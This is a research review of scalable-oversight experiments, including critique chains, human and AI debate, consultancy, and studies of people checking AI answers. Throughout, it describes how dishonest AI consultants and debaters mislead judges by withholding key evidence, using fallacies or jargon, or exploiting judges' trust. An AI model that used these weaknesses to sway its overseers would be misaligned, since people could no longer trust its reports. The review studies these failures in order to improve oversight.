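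One of these sets contains arguments about whether a given Python program is correct, and the evaluator judges whether the argument is sound. When the argument attacks the program, the evaluator is writing a critique of a critique. Experts' descriptions of the mistake matched the reference description 59.6% of the time when the argument reached the wrong verdict about the program, but only 26.4% of the time when it reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning. The best AI model scored 76.8% on the first kind and 40.1% on the second. These low figures partly reflect disagreement between experts over how to describe an error, and an AI model decided which descriptions matched. Even so, the drop suggests that both experts and models look less closely at an argument once they agree with its conclusion.

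This creates a risk, in any procedure with a reply, that an honest and accurate reply will turn a correct rejection into a false acceptance. Suppose a function that averages temperatures wrongly includes the −999 values that failed sensors report. The critic overlooks this and objects only that the code crashes on an empty list. An engineer who rejects the code because of that objection has made the right decision for a bad reason. The producer then replies, truthfully, that the specification excludes empty lists. The engineer checks the clause, finds that the producer is right, and accepts code that will report wrong temperatures.

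The engineer can avoid this by treating the refuted objection as withdrawn and then checking the code for other faults, but that takes some of the time the reply was supposed to save. An experiment on replies should therefore include wrong answers for which the critic has named the wrong fault. If the experiment includes only critics who are entirely right or entirely mistaken, it will make replies look safer than they are.

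### Chains of critique written by people

Wen and colleagues tested the second step directly. They proposed that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that the same holds at each further level. They gave 32 annotators 64 multiple-choice questions per task. Annotators had up to twenty minutes per question and could not use outside references. The questions came from Chinese examinations, including the Gaokao (the national university entrance examination) and CET-6 (an English test for university students).

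| Level | What the annotator reads | What the annotator writes |
|---|---|---|
| Response | The question, with its source text if there is one | An answer and the reasons for it |
| Critique | The same, plus two responses | An assessment of both responses and a final answer |
| Critique of critiques | The same, plus two critiques | An assessment of both critiques and a final answer |
| Third-order critique | The same, plus two critiques of critiques | An assessment of both and a final answer |

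At every level the annotator may side with one text, accept both, or reject both and give a different answer. In one example, the question asks which of four options fails to illustrate the value of handing down traditional crafts. One response gives farm tools as the answer. The other gives an option about medical pottery, because the passage mentions only household pottery. Both critics agree with the second response. The annotator who critiques their critiques also agrees, and objects only that one critic gave a weak reason for rejecting the first response.

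On Gaokao mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% for responses to 82.5% for critiques, 90.6% for critiques of critiques and 93.8% for third-order critiques. The gains are large, though the last is a difference of two questions out of 64.

But each level also takes more work, and more work helps even without criticism. If five people answer independently and each has a 66.3% chance of being right on every question, the majority is right about 78% of the time. On two other tests, Wen and colleagues' control, a vote that took equal effort, did about as well as critiques of critiques. It scored 60.8% against 60.9% on CET-6 and tied on Gaokao Chinese. An organisation could have done about as well on those two tests by collecting more answers and counting them.

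The vote has practical limits that the scores don't reflect. It needs several people who can each attempt the question, and it works only when their answers can be counted. An engineer reviewing one program doesn't have five independent programs or a list of four options. Critiques of critiques might still help there, but the experiment gives little reason to expect them to help more than the same amount of work spent another way.

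### Chains written by a model

In a second experiment, the model wrote the chain and a person judged it, which is much closer to an expert settling a dispute between AI systems. Wen and colleagues used the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model. The model answered each question, criticised its own answers, and then criticised its own critiques. A person read the chain up to some level and gave a final answer. The questions came from Gaokao mathematics and TEM4, a Chinese exam for students specialising in English. The researchers left out questions that the model always or never got right, because its outputs on those were too uniform to be useful.

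The table gives the results for TEM4. The columns headed "model" give the accuracy of the last AI-written texts that the person read.

| What the person reads | Person, with 7B model | 7B model | Person, with 72B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 34.4% | – | 34.4% | – |
| And the model's responses | 59.4% | 52.3% | 67.2% | 65.6% |
| And its critiques | 67.2% | 61.7% | 64.1% | 65.6% |
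| And its critiques of critiques | 64.1% | 64.8% | 71.9% | 68.0% |

The largest gain came from seeing the model's responses. People answering alone scored 34.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. When they saw the responses, they scored 59.4% or 67.2%, depending on the model. Adding critiques then raised the number of correct answers by five with the smaller model and lowered it by two with the larger one.

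The last step, adding critiques of critiques, matters most here. Each question counts for 1.6 points, so on TEM4 people got two fewer questions right after this step with the smaller model and five more with the larger. On mathematics with the larger model, people who read responses and critiques scored 70.3%, and those who also read critiques of critiques scored 65.6%, a loss of three questions. Across all three comparisons, people got 129 of 192 questions right both with and without critiques of critiques.

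That total does not prove that the extra step does nothing, because the experiment was too small to detect a benefit of the size an organisation might reasonably hope for. If the rulings were independent, the difference between two scores on 64 questions would have a standard error of about eight points, or five questions, and none of the three changes is larger than that. Even the pooled result is compatible with a true gain or loss of about nine points.

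The mathematics results with the smaller model are for the earlier step, in which people were given critiques but not critiques of critiques. People scored 53.1% with the model's responses and 56.3% when they also had its critiques, a gain of two questions. The model's responses were correct 46.1% of the time.

People usually did better than the AI texts they were judging. Wen and colleagues conclude that this was consistent, but the TEM4 results contain two exceptions. With the smaller model, people who had read everything scored 64.1%, while its critiques of critiques were right 64.8% of the time. With the larger model, people who had read responses and critiques scored 64.1%, and the critiques alone were right 65.6% of the time.

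Copying the model's latest verdict is a useful baseline because it takes a person only as long as reading one line. At the final level, people working with the larger model beat this baseline by 3.9 points on TEM4 and 1.6 points on mathematics, while those working with the smaller model fell 0.8 points short of it on TEM4. Their average advantage was about 1.6 points, or one question in 64, compared with 4.2 points on the same three pairings at the level before. These differences are also small enough to be chance, but they fit the worrying possibility that people may contribute less independent judgment as the model supplies more of the argument.

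### Minutes and confidence

The extra reading didn't slow people down much. On TEM4, people working alone averaged 22.4 minutes per question, compared with 17.6 minutes with the smaller model's responses and 16.6 minutes with the larger model's. Having the responses accounted for most of the time saved and most of the accuracy gained.

Critiques of critiques changed the time evaluators took only slightly, and not always in the same direction. With the smaller model, the average time on TEM4 fell from 18.1 to 16.5 minutes. With the larger model, it rose from 15.5 to 16.9 minutes on TEM4 and from 21.3 to 22.9 minutes on mathematics. Averaged over the three comparisons, the time rose by about half a minute. Some of these averages exceed the first experiment's twenty-minute limit, so the researchers can't have enforced that limit strictly here, if they applied it at all.

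Even a small change in time is informative, because people at the last level had two more texts to read. Either they read quickly or the extra texts let them skip some checking. Wen and colleagues favour the second explanation, suggesting that higher levels shift people's attention from details to general principles, give them a structure for thinking about the problem, and replace an open question with a comparison between two texts. They didn't test these mechanisms separately, and people would also finish quickly if they had stopped checking and started trusting the model.

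Confidence can help distinguish the two, if it rises only when accuracy does. On TEM4, people's average self-rated confidence rose from 3.23 when they worked alone to 3.75 with the smaller model's responses, and accuracy also rose steeply. When critiques of critiques were added, confidence and accuracy moved in opposite directions. With the smaller model, confidence rose from 3.77 to 3.80 while accuracy fell by two questions, and with the larger model, confidence fell from 3.86 to 3.81 while accuracy rose by five. In mathematics both fell, with confidence going from 3.63 to 3.47. These averages can't show whether people were most confident on the questions they got right, which an organisation would need to know before accepting confident rulings without review.

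### When the critiques disagree

Wen and colleagues also had models do all the judging, and here they separated the cases by whether the texts being judged were right, so disputes can be examined alone. The models were Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (14 billion), both far weaker than current systems.

When both critiques were right, the model's critique of critiques was right 89.8% of the time for Gemma and 97.1% for Qwen. When both were wrong, it was right only 4.8% and 1.6% of the time. When only one critique was right, the figures were 46.5% and 55.7%. So these models mostly repeated the critiques' answer when the two agreed, and did about as well as a coin toss when they disagreed.

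On hard questions, most of the improvement in accuracy came from the first critique. The researchers selected questions that a model had answered correctly at least once but less than 70% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, Gemma's accuracy rose from 24.7% for responses to 40.0% for critiques, then fell to 34.7% for critiques of critiques. On competition mathematics it rose from 22.8% to 26.1%, then to 26.9%. Across the two models tested on these two sets and a set of graduate-level science questions, critiques of critiques were more accurate than critiques only in mathematics. Part of the first rise would have happened anyway, because a fresh attempt would tend to do better on questions chosen for their poor responses. This selection effect doesn't explain the lack of progress afterwards. Other experiments have also found that a single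 critique gives model judges most of the benefit.

The human results aren't broken down this way. Two responses from the same model will often agree, leaving no dispute to settle, so an average over all 64 questions dilutes any effect that critiques of critiques have on real disputes. Reanalyzing only the questions on which the two critiques gave different answers would take little work and would address the expert's problem much more directly than the published averages do.

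### How a second critic differs from a producer

In Wen and colleagues' chains, each level adds material to everything below it, so people who read critiques of critiques had more text as well as a new kind of text. The majority vote controls for the work of producing a chain but not for what the final judge reads. No group read additional ordinary critiques of the same length instead.

The evaluators were also not experts in the relevant sense. They started from 34.4% on TEM4, so almost any competent text could help them, and they had no references or tools. The programmers in McAleese and colleagues' study could run the code. Someone who can do that may need the reply only to find the right test, or may not need it at all. Exam questions also don't give separate rates of false acceptance and false rejection, because people choose among options instead of accepting or rejecting one answer.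 The experiment therefore can't show whether critiques of critiques made people more lenient towards wrong answers, which is the main danger of hearing from an answer's producer.

A second critic with no answer of its own to defend could confirm that the specification excludes empty lists and also report that the code mishandles the value −999, which a producer defending its code has no incentive to mention. But the producer may have information about why the code was written as it was, which a second critic would have to infer. Each has a different advantage, so results for a producer's replies can't be assumed to apply to a second critic's critiques, or vice versa.

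In the AI-written chains, one model wrote the responses, the critiques and the critiques of critiques, so a misunderstanding in the first text could carry through to the rest. A model may also judge its own critiques too leniently. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports signs that an AI system was more lenient toward a critique it had written than toward critiques by people, though this was a very small case with four human reviewers. Using a different model as the second critic would reduce both problems. So would having the model that wrote the response reply to an independent critic, provided that the person settling the dispute remembers that the model is defending its own response.

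## Human judges of debates about a text they cannot fully read

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers ran debate experiments on one set of reading questions. The first two found no benefit for human judges, and the later ones found a large benefit. The researchers also changed how much of the text the judge could read, how long the debaters argued and what they compared debate with, so the improvement has several possible causes.

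The questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of multiple-choice questions about English texts averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). People scored 93.5% on the questions, but annotators under time pressure could answer only half of them. The debate experiments mostly used science-fiction stories from this set and kept the right answer to each question and one tempting wrong answer, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. Each debater acts as producer for one answer and critic of the other.

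### Counterarguments in 2022

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers, some right and some wrong. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and was supported by one to three short extracts from the story. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer, and it was five times larger if the answer was wrong.

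The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They had 90 seconds with the whole story on screen. In some conditions they also saw the extracts, or both the extracts and the arguments. Clicking on an extract took the judge to its place in the story.

| The judge sees | Accuracy | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% | 69 seconds |
| Story and extracts | 73.3% | 54 seconds |
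| Story, extracts and arguments | 71.7% | 57 seconds |

The accuracy figures cover the questions whose wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers, about half of the total. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions. The extracts raised accuracy by about five points and saved fifteen seconds, and the arguments brought no further benefit. Judges were slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, although the arguments for right answers were no longer than those for wrong ones.

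Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the writers had worked independently, so neither argument pointed out the faults in the other. They tested this later that year in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They recruited writers to read the stories and rebut the existing arguments. For each question, the judges could now read an argument for each answer and a counterargument to each argument.

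This time the judges were 16 freelancers, the better-performing half of a group of 32. They had access to the story but at most five minutes per judgment. They ruled once after the first arguments and again after the counterarguments, which makes this an early and fairly direct test of whether replies help. In a comparison condition, judges also ruled twice but saw only the extracts. Judges could abstain. One payment scheme made abstaining worthwhile for a judge who was less than 60% sure, and the other for a judge less than 75% sure.

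| Material, and confidence below which abstaining paid | Right, first → second ruling | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts and arguments, 60% | 72.8% → 72.2% | 20.4% → 20.7% | 6.8% → 7.1% |
| Extracts only, 60% | 74.8% → 74.8% | 17.1% → 17.5% | 8.0% → 7.7% |
| Extracts and arguments, 75% | 60.6% → 64.7% | 13.3% → 13.3% | 26.1% → 22.0% |
| Extracts only, 75% | 63.3% → 66.7% | 13.7% → 13.7% | 23.0% → 19.6% |

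Under the stricter scheme, judges' accuracy rose by 4.1 points after they read the counterarguments. But it also rose by 3.4 points among judges who read no arguments, so most of the gain came from having a second look. The difference between the two changes puts the effect of the counterarguments at +0.7 points under that scheme, and the same calculation gives −0.6 under the other. Neither the arguments nor the counterarguments had a statistically reliable effect on accuracy. With only 16 judges, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

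The counterarguments made judging take longer. In a pilot where judges could not yet see the story, the better judges took a median of 73 seconds to rule on the first arguments and another 56 seconds to rule again after the counterarguments.

Poor writing doesn't explain the result. In a sample that Parrish and colleagues checked, 90% of the counterarguments for right answers and 85% of those for wrong answers clearly responded to the argument they attacked. The checkers also gave them average quality ratings above seven out of ten.

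The counterarguments may have contained little new information for judges. In one example, the question is about an alien ship's main concern. The right answer is that the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is that it wants to deliver them to bounty hunters. The first argument for the right answer already includes the point that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and the counterargument on the same side repeats it.

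Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate's usefulness elsewhere may not carry over to reading comprehension, though it might still help with highly technical tasks. They also noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, had two partly defensible answers. A reply can't settle such a dispute by pointing to a fact.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a producer's rebuttal, because judges received replies from both sides together. The replies also came from writers recruited after the first arguments were written, so each was closer to a critique of a critique than to a producer's defense of its own work.

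### Judges who could not open the story

In 2023, Michael and colleagues no longer gave the judge the story. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. After simultaneous opening statements, the debaters took turns of up to 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotations. The software marked genuine quotations so that the judge could trust them. The judge could question both sides after each round and decided when to stop.

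They ran the same procedures with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants. People judged in all four settings.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

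The ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly zero to twenty points. Each human debate took around two person-hours, so a much larger sample would have required a lot of labor.

Debates took 32% fewer rounds than consultancies, but debaters wrote more per round, so the judge read only about 10% less text. Under the scoring formula given earlier, a judge who reports 50% at the start and stops there gets −1. On average, only the human debates beat that score and so were worth a judge's time.

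GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also poor at defending wrong answers as a consultant, which partly explains why judges were more accurate with GPT-4 consultants than with human ones. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, so the ten-point gain is over a weak baseline.

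One debate shows what later rounds can add. The question asks why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. The right answer is that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements, the judge gave the right answer a probability of 30%. In the next round, the debater defending that answer showed that Pashkov matched the "fat little Russian" whom the Cubans accused of framing them. The judge moved to 60%, and also admitted to misreading the opening statements. The debater then quoted a line in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice for ammunition in a stolen car, and the judge moved to 99%.

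If this debate had ended after the opening statements, the judge would probably have chosen the wrong answer. The researchers picked the transcript because it was interesting, so it doesn't show how often later rounds correct a ruling. Also, a line from the story decided the debate, and a judge with the story open might have found that line without a debater's help.

Michael and colleagues give three reasons why they may have succeeded where the 2022 experiments failed:

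- Their debates had no fixed end. A debater always had to expect another reply from the opponent, which discourages lying, whereas the 2022 writers knew that nobody would answer their counterarguments.
- The judge could ask questions and demand particular evidence.
- The judge could not read the story, and so had to rely on the debaters. In 2022, judges could learn enough by skimming the story to pay little attention to the arguments.

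The experiment changed all three at once, and it also changed the comparison. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments helped people who already had the story and the extracts. The 2023 experiment tested whether two opposed debaters were better than one consultant. Debate could be better than a single consultant and still not help people who already had the story and the extracts.

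The judges' mistakes in the human debates offer some support for letting both sides reply. In a quarter of them, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Michael and colleagues recommend requiring at least one more round. But this figure covers only mistakes, so it doesn't show whether judges who stopped early were wrong more often than those who continued. More often, in 46% of the mistakes, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence from the story. In 21%, a debater had failed to respond to the other side.

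### Language models as debaters

By early 2024, language models could argue well enough to replace the human debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) again hid the stories from the judge and let debaters use verified quotations. Debates lasted three rounds. Both sides wrote at the same time, so each could criticise the other in round two and defend itself in round three. Transcripts were limited to 900 words in both debate and consultancy.

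Twenty-one people, whom the researchers had trained and selected, made 953 judgments on 47 questions. Language models also judged.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | About 89% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The figures for people with no help and for people with the whole story come from different sets of questions than the debate result, so small differences between them and that result mean little. The 89% comes from annotators answering QuALITY's hard questions, and Khan and colleagues expected people to do at least that well on the clearer questions they had selected.

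These results weaken two of the three explanations for the 2023 success. Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, so interaction doesn't seem to have been necessary. Open-ended debate doesn't seem to have been necessary either, since these debates ended after three rounds. The remaining explanation is that the story was hidden from the judges, though three rounds still gave debaters more chances to respond than the single counterargument of 2022.

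Khan and colleagues also tested what happens when debaters become more persuasive. A debater wrote up to 32 versions of each argument, and another model, which couldn't see the story, picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. In a tournament among 20 debaters, this selection helped arguments for the right answer more than arguments for the wrong one. When each debater argued against a copy of itself, judges ruled more accurately on debates between the more persuasive models. In consultancy, however, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

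Most of this evidence comes from model judges. In a smaller comparison, human judges also ruled less accurately when the debaters were less persuasive models. More persuasive debaters may be persuasive partly because they use the story better. Within each family of models, they used more verified quotations, and the model judges were told to trust only verified quotations.

The researchers varied the number of rounds only for model judges, from one to six. In the first round neither debater has seen the other's argument, so adding rounds tests whether replies help. They did not help, and model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same as the debate went on, while the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second round. Arnesen and colleagues, who trained models to debate QuALITY questions, likewise found that a model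 judge was equally accurate on one-turn and two-turn debates.

People may use replies better than those models did. In a survey of sixteen of Khan and colleagues' human judges, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. But judges can find a longer debate helpful without ruling more accurately, and the experiment did not measure people's accuracy after one round.

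### Evidence or rebuttal

When the judge cannot see the story, a debater can quote it to reveal a fact and then explain why that fact favours one answer. Elasky and colleagues argue that some of debate's success on QuALITY comes from revealing facts, since the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage.

Khan and colleagues gave a model judge quotations alone, arguments alone or both. The judge was much more accurate with quotations alone than with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. The arguments let the debater with the wrong answer explain the evidence away. In the 2022 study, people also did slightly better with extracts alone than with extracts and arguments.

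The human judges in 2024 also seem to have depended on quotations. In the survey, 81% said they mostly relied on them. Khan and colleagues found that, in the debates people had judged wrongly, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations in 67% of cases and had failed to respond properly to the opponent in 26%.

The amount of evidence can't be the whole explanation, however. In 2023, judges saw 5.8% of the story on average in consultancies and only 3.5% in debates, yet they were more accurate after debates. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent had the chance to refute it and didn't. If they are right, the chance to reply is useful even when it produces no new quotation.

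Another explanation is that the opponent chooses different evidence. A dishonest consultant can fill several rounds with quotations and leave out the one that matters. In 52% of the mistaken rulings on human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent can reveal that evidence in its opening statement, before any replies. Measuring how much the replies add would require showing some judges every quotation from the full debate without the later arguments. None of these experiments did that with people who could not see the story.

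A more recent experiment did not allow new evidence in the rebuttals. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about who committed the crime in a detective story they had not read. Each side presented selected facts, made its argument and gave a rebuttal that could reinterpret the evidence already presented. The researchers rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal, for example to make them longer or to include jargon or logical fallacies.

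The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the altered side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), across debates in which that side was right and debates in which it was wrong. Replies that persuade in this way don't help a judge tell which side is right.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to live debates. Liu and colleagues left the opponent's speeches unchanged after the rewriting, so the opponent could not point out a new fallacy. They also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges. Because they altered the argument and the rebuttal together, the result can't show how much the rebuttal contributed.

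### When the judge can open the source

Khan and colleagues' human judges, who could not read the stories, were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after a debate, nearly matching the score of about 89% for people who could read them. An engineer with the code and the specification open already has the access that the debaters were supplying, so these results don't show whether a debate, or a reply within it, would help that engineer.

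*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the QuALITY judges as "artificially limited". Before deciding to hide the story from the judge, Khan and colleagues tried debates in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. With GPT-4 in every role, debate did worse than the best method without debate on nine of ten sets of questions. Having the weaker Claude 2 judge GPT-4 debaters brought no improvement either. Khan and colleagues suggest that a judge who can work on the question directly may ignore the debate. Later experiments, including those of Carro and colleagues on factual claims, don't give debaters privileged access to the answer.

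As with OpenAI's code reviewer, access to the source can prevent false objections without any reply. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports tests in which language models looked for errors in text with and without its source. On news summaries, a model wrongly flagged 80% of the correct sentences without the original article and 31% with it. In another comparison, a frontier model without the source did worse than a mid-range model that had it. The tests used model judges and involved no debate, but an engineer who can look up the clause on empty lists has a similar advantage.

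An engineer who has a 300-page specification but only ten minutes to read it is in much the same position as the judges in the first 2022 experiment, who had a whole story but only 90 seconds. Those judges became faster and more accurate when they received extracts linked to their place in the story, and adding arguments brought no further improvement. If engineers are similar, the most useful part of the producer's reply in the sensor case would be the number of the clause that excludes empty lists. The comparison is loose, though, because following a short story takes no special training, whereas an engineer who has found the clause might still need the producer's explanation to apply it.

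## Human judges who already hold a view

An engineer usually has an opinion before judging a dispute. In the sensor case, the engineer may have read the code and thought it was fine, or may trust the producer because its last fifty answers were right. The engineer may therefore rule correctly after the exchange without having been helped by it. Researchers can check this by asking for a ruling both before and after the arguments, which also shows how often the arguments lead people to abandon a correct view.

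### A ruling before and after

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States about COVID-19 and chose 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream views, while the other half believed that the virus was man-made and doubted that vaccines and masks work. The judges decided whether claims were true, such as the claim that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles.

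Each judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, read three rounds of argument from GPT-4o, during which they could ask questions, and then answered again. In debates, two copies of the model made opening arguments, rebutted each other and made closing arguments. In consultancies, one copy argued for an answer chosen at random. The model could cite web pages, some of them unreliable, but judges could not read the pages, so they depended on the model for evidence, much as judges do in hidden-text debates. The researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

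Carro and colleagues chose topics on which people hold weaker opinions, such as supersonic flight and nuclear fusion. Each judge first picked one of two general statements, for instance that people have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. The judge then chose between two specific statements, for instance that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. In one debate, the side defending the false statement argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," which sounds sensible to anyone who already doubts that such aircraft exist.

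The study had 507 participants across five experiments. Of these, 92 judged a debate and then answered the same question again, and 80 judged a consultancy. The table gives accuracy before and after the arguments in both studies.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, all judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
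| Technology claims, all judges | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Right about the general topic | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Wrong about the general topic | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |

In both studies, judges became more accurate after debates but not after consultancies. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and by only 4.7 among sceptics, a difference that could be chance. Debate helped both groups equally, by about seven points, but they responded differently to a lone consultant.

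The comparison with consultancy has weaknesses in both studies. In the COVID-19 study, all the judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more capable and more practiced. In the technology study, the debate group started ten points behind the consultancy group and below chance, so it had more room to improve. Its final lead of nine points has a standard error of about 7.6 points.

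The evidence for a rise within the technology debates is stronger (p = 0.028). Nineteen of the 92 judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. But most of the judges who were wrong about the general topic still gave the wrong answer after the debate.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. They scored 50.6% on the first question, before the debate, and 58.4% on the second, after it. The second score is not significantly better than chance, and the two questions may differ in difficulty. The researchers take its similarity to the 57.6% in the ordinary debates as a sign that the benefit transfers. But the uncertainty in that comparison extends about 15 points in one direction and 13 in the other, so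 the result is also compatible with no transfer.

### Talking people out of a right answer

An expert is more likely than these judges to start with the right answer, and so has more to lose from a persuasive argument. In the technology debates, 38 judges were right at the start and four of them (10.5%) changed to the wrong answer. Of the 54 who were wrong, 19 (35.2%) changed to the right one. If p is the share of judges who start out right, debate raises accuracy only when

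0.352(1 − p) > 0.105p,

which requires p to be below about 77%. At the same rates, a group that began 90% right would end about 84% right.

The COVID-19 results show the same pattern. Among judges who began with less than 40% confidence, the reported rates imply that accuracy rose from about 57% to 77%, although there were only about thirty such sessions. Judges who began with more than 70% confidence gained at most about three percentage points. Debate corrected a third of their wrong answers but changed 13.1% of their right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, debate no longer improves accuracy once judges are initially right more than about 72% of the time.

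These thresholds may not apply to experts. Someone who is right for good reasons should be harder to mislead than someone who guessed correctly, and so should abandon fewer right answers. But the gains in both studies came mostly from people who were unsure or mistaken, so an organisation can't assume that its engineers would gain as much.

A lone consultant did far more damage. When the COVID-19 results are pooled across consultants who agreed and disagreed with the judge, judges ended up siding with the consultant in 84% of sessions when it was right and in 63% when it was wrong. When a consultant argued against a judge who had been right, half the judges gave up the right answer, and an engineer who hears only from the producer runs the same risk.

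### Confidence with and without an opponent

Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate lowered the judges' average score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy raised it from 0.266 to 0.335, so after a consultancy the judges did worse than if they had always said 50%.

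In the technology study, average confidence rose from 57% to 73% after consultancy, although accuracy fell slightly. After debate, confidence rose from 58% to 68%, with a real gain in accuracy. Confidence also helped somewhat in deciding which rulings to accept. In a pooled set of debate judges, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75.0% of those who were at least 85% confident, but only 27.6% of the judges were that confident.

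### Three judges instead of one

An organisation could also ask several people to judge the same dispute. Carro and colleagues estimated the benefit by sorting people who had separately judged the same debate into 72 groups of three. A majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final figure for any procedure with human judges.

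Most of that rise comes from the debate, since the groups also voted before it. The final scores better show what voting adds. Across the three experiments that supplied the voters, individuals were right about 59% of the time after the debate, so a simple majority added about four points and weighting another three. The gain from weighting amounts to two groups out of 72. Each group ruling also takes three people's time.

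Discussion was less useful than voting. In one experiment, groups of people talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. In another, each person discussed the debate with two AI models, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, or three more people out of 105. Confidence again rose by about five points.

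### Weaker models on the same debates

When models judged the technology debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Some of the small models seemed to respond more to the order of the arguments than to their content. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the right answer came first and 42.4% when it came second.

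GPT-5.2's gain shows that a judge who usually starts out right can still benefit from a debate, so the thresholds above don't apply to every judge. Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of the time before it read anything, so people who copied its answers would have been right far more often than people who read a debate between two copies of a stronger model.

A model told to hold an opinion is evidently an unreliable substitute for a person who has one. When the researchers instructed models to hold a mistaken general belief, to imitate the people who had one, debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further from the truth, from 13.1% to 8.1%, but moved Gemini 2.5 Pro towards it, from 3.5% to 20.2%. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o judged debates more accurately when it played a particular human judge, with that person's background and beliefs, than when it judged as itself. Its accuracy was 78.5% when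 the debaters also knew whom it was playing, compared with 69.8% as itself.

### Checking that made people surer

The most common view that judges already hold may be that the AI is probably right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), who also produced *FindTheFlaws*, studied this directly in *Confirmation Bias*. They paid 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave a probability before reading GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after researching the question online for about twenty minutes. The researchers told them that the model was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

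Participants were on average more confident in the model's answer after researching it than before, even when the answer was wrong. If people weigh evidence well, their confidence in wrong answers should fall on average, though bad luck will sometimes raise it. Many participants seem to have treated finding no contradiction as confirmation. One, who had become surer of a wrong answer, reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

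The participants' research had some value, because they moved towards the model's answer less when it was wrong. But their final accuracy was about 74%, slightly below what they would have scored by copying the model, even though each participant spent about sixteen hours on research, at twenty minutes a question.

Half the participants also received a list of six questions, written by the same model, to help them check its answer. The lists didn't help: participants who had them were right 73% of the time, against 74% for the rest, a difference that could be chance. Experts who reviewed the lists for the model's wrong answers thought that only 39% of the questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the questions the model had marked as high priority, they thought only 55% would.

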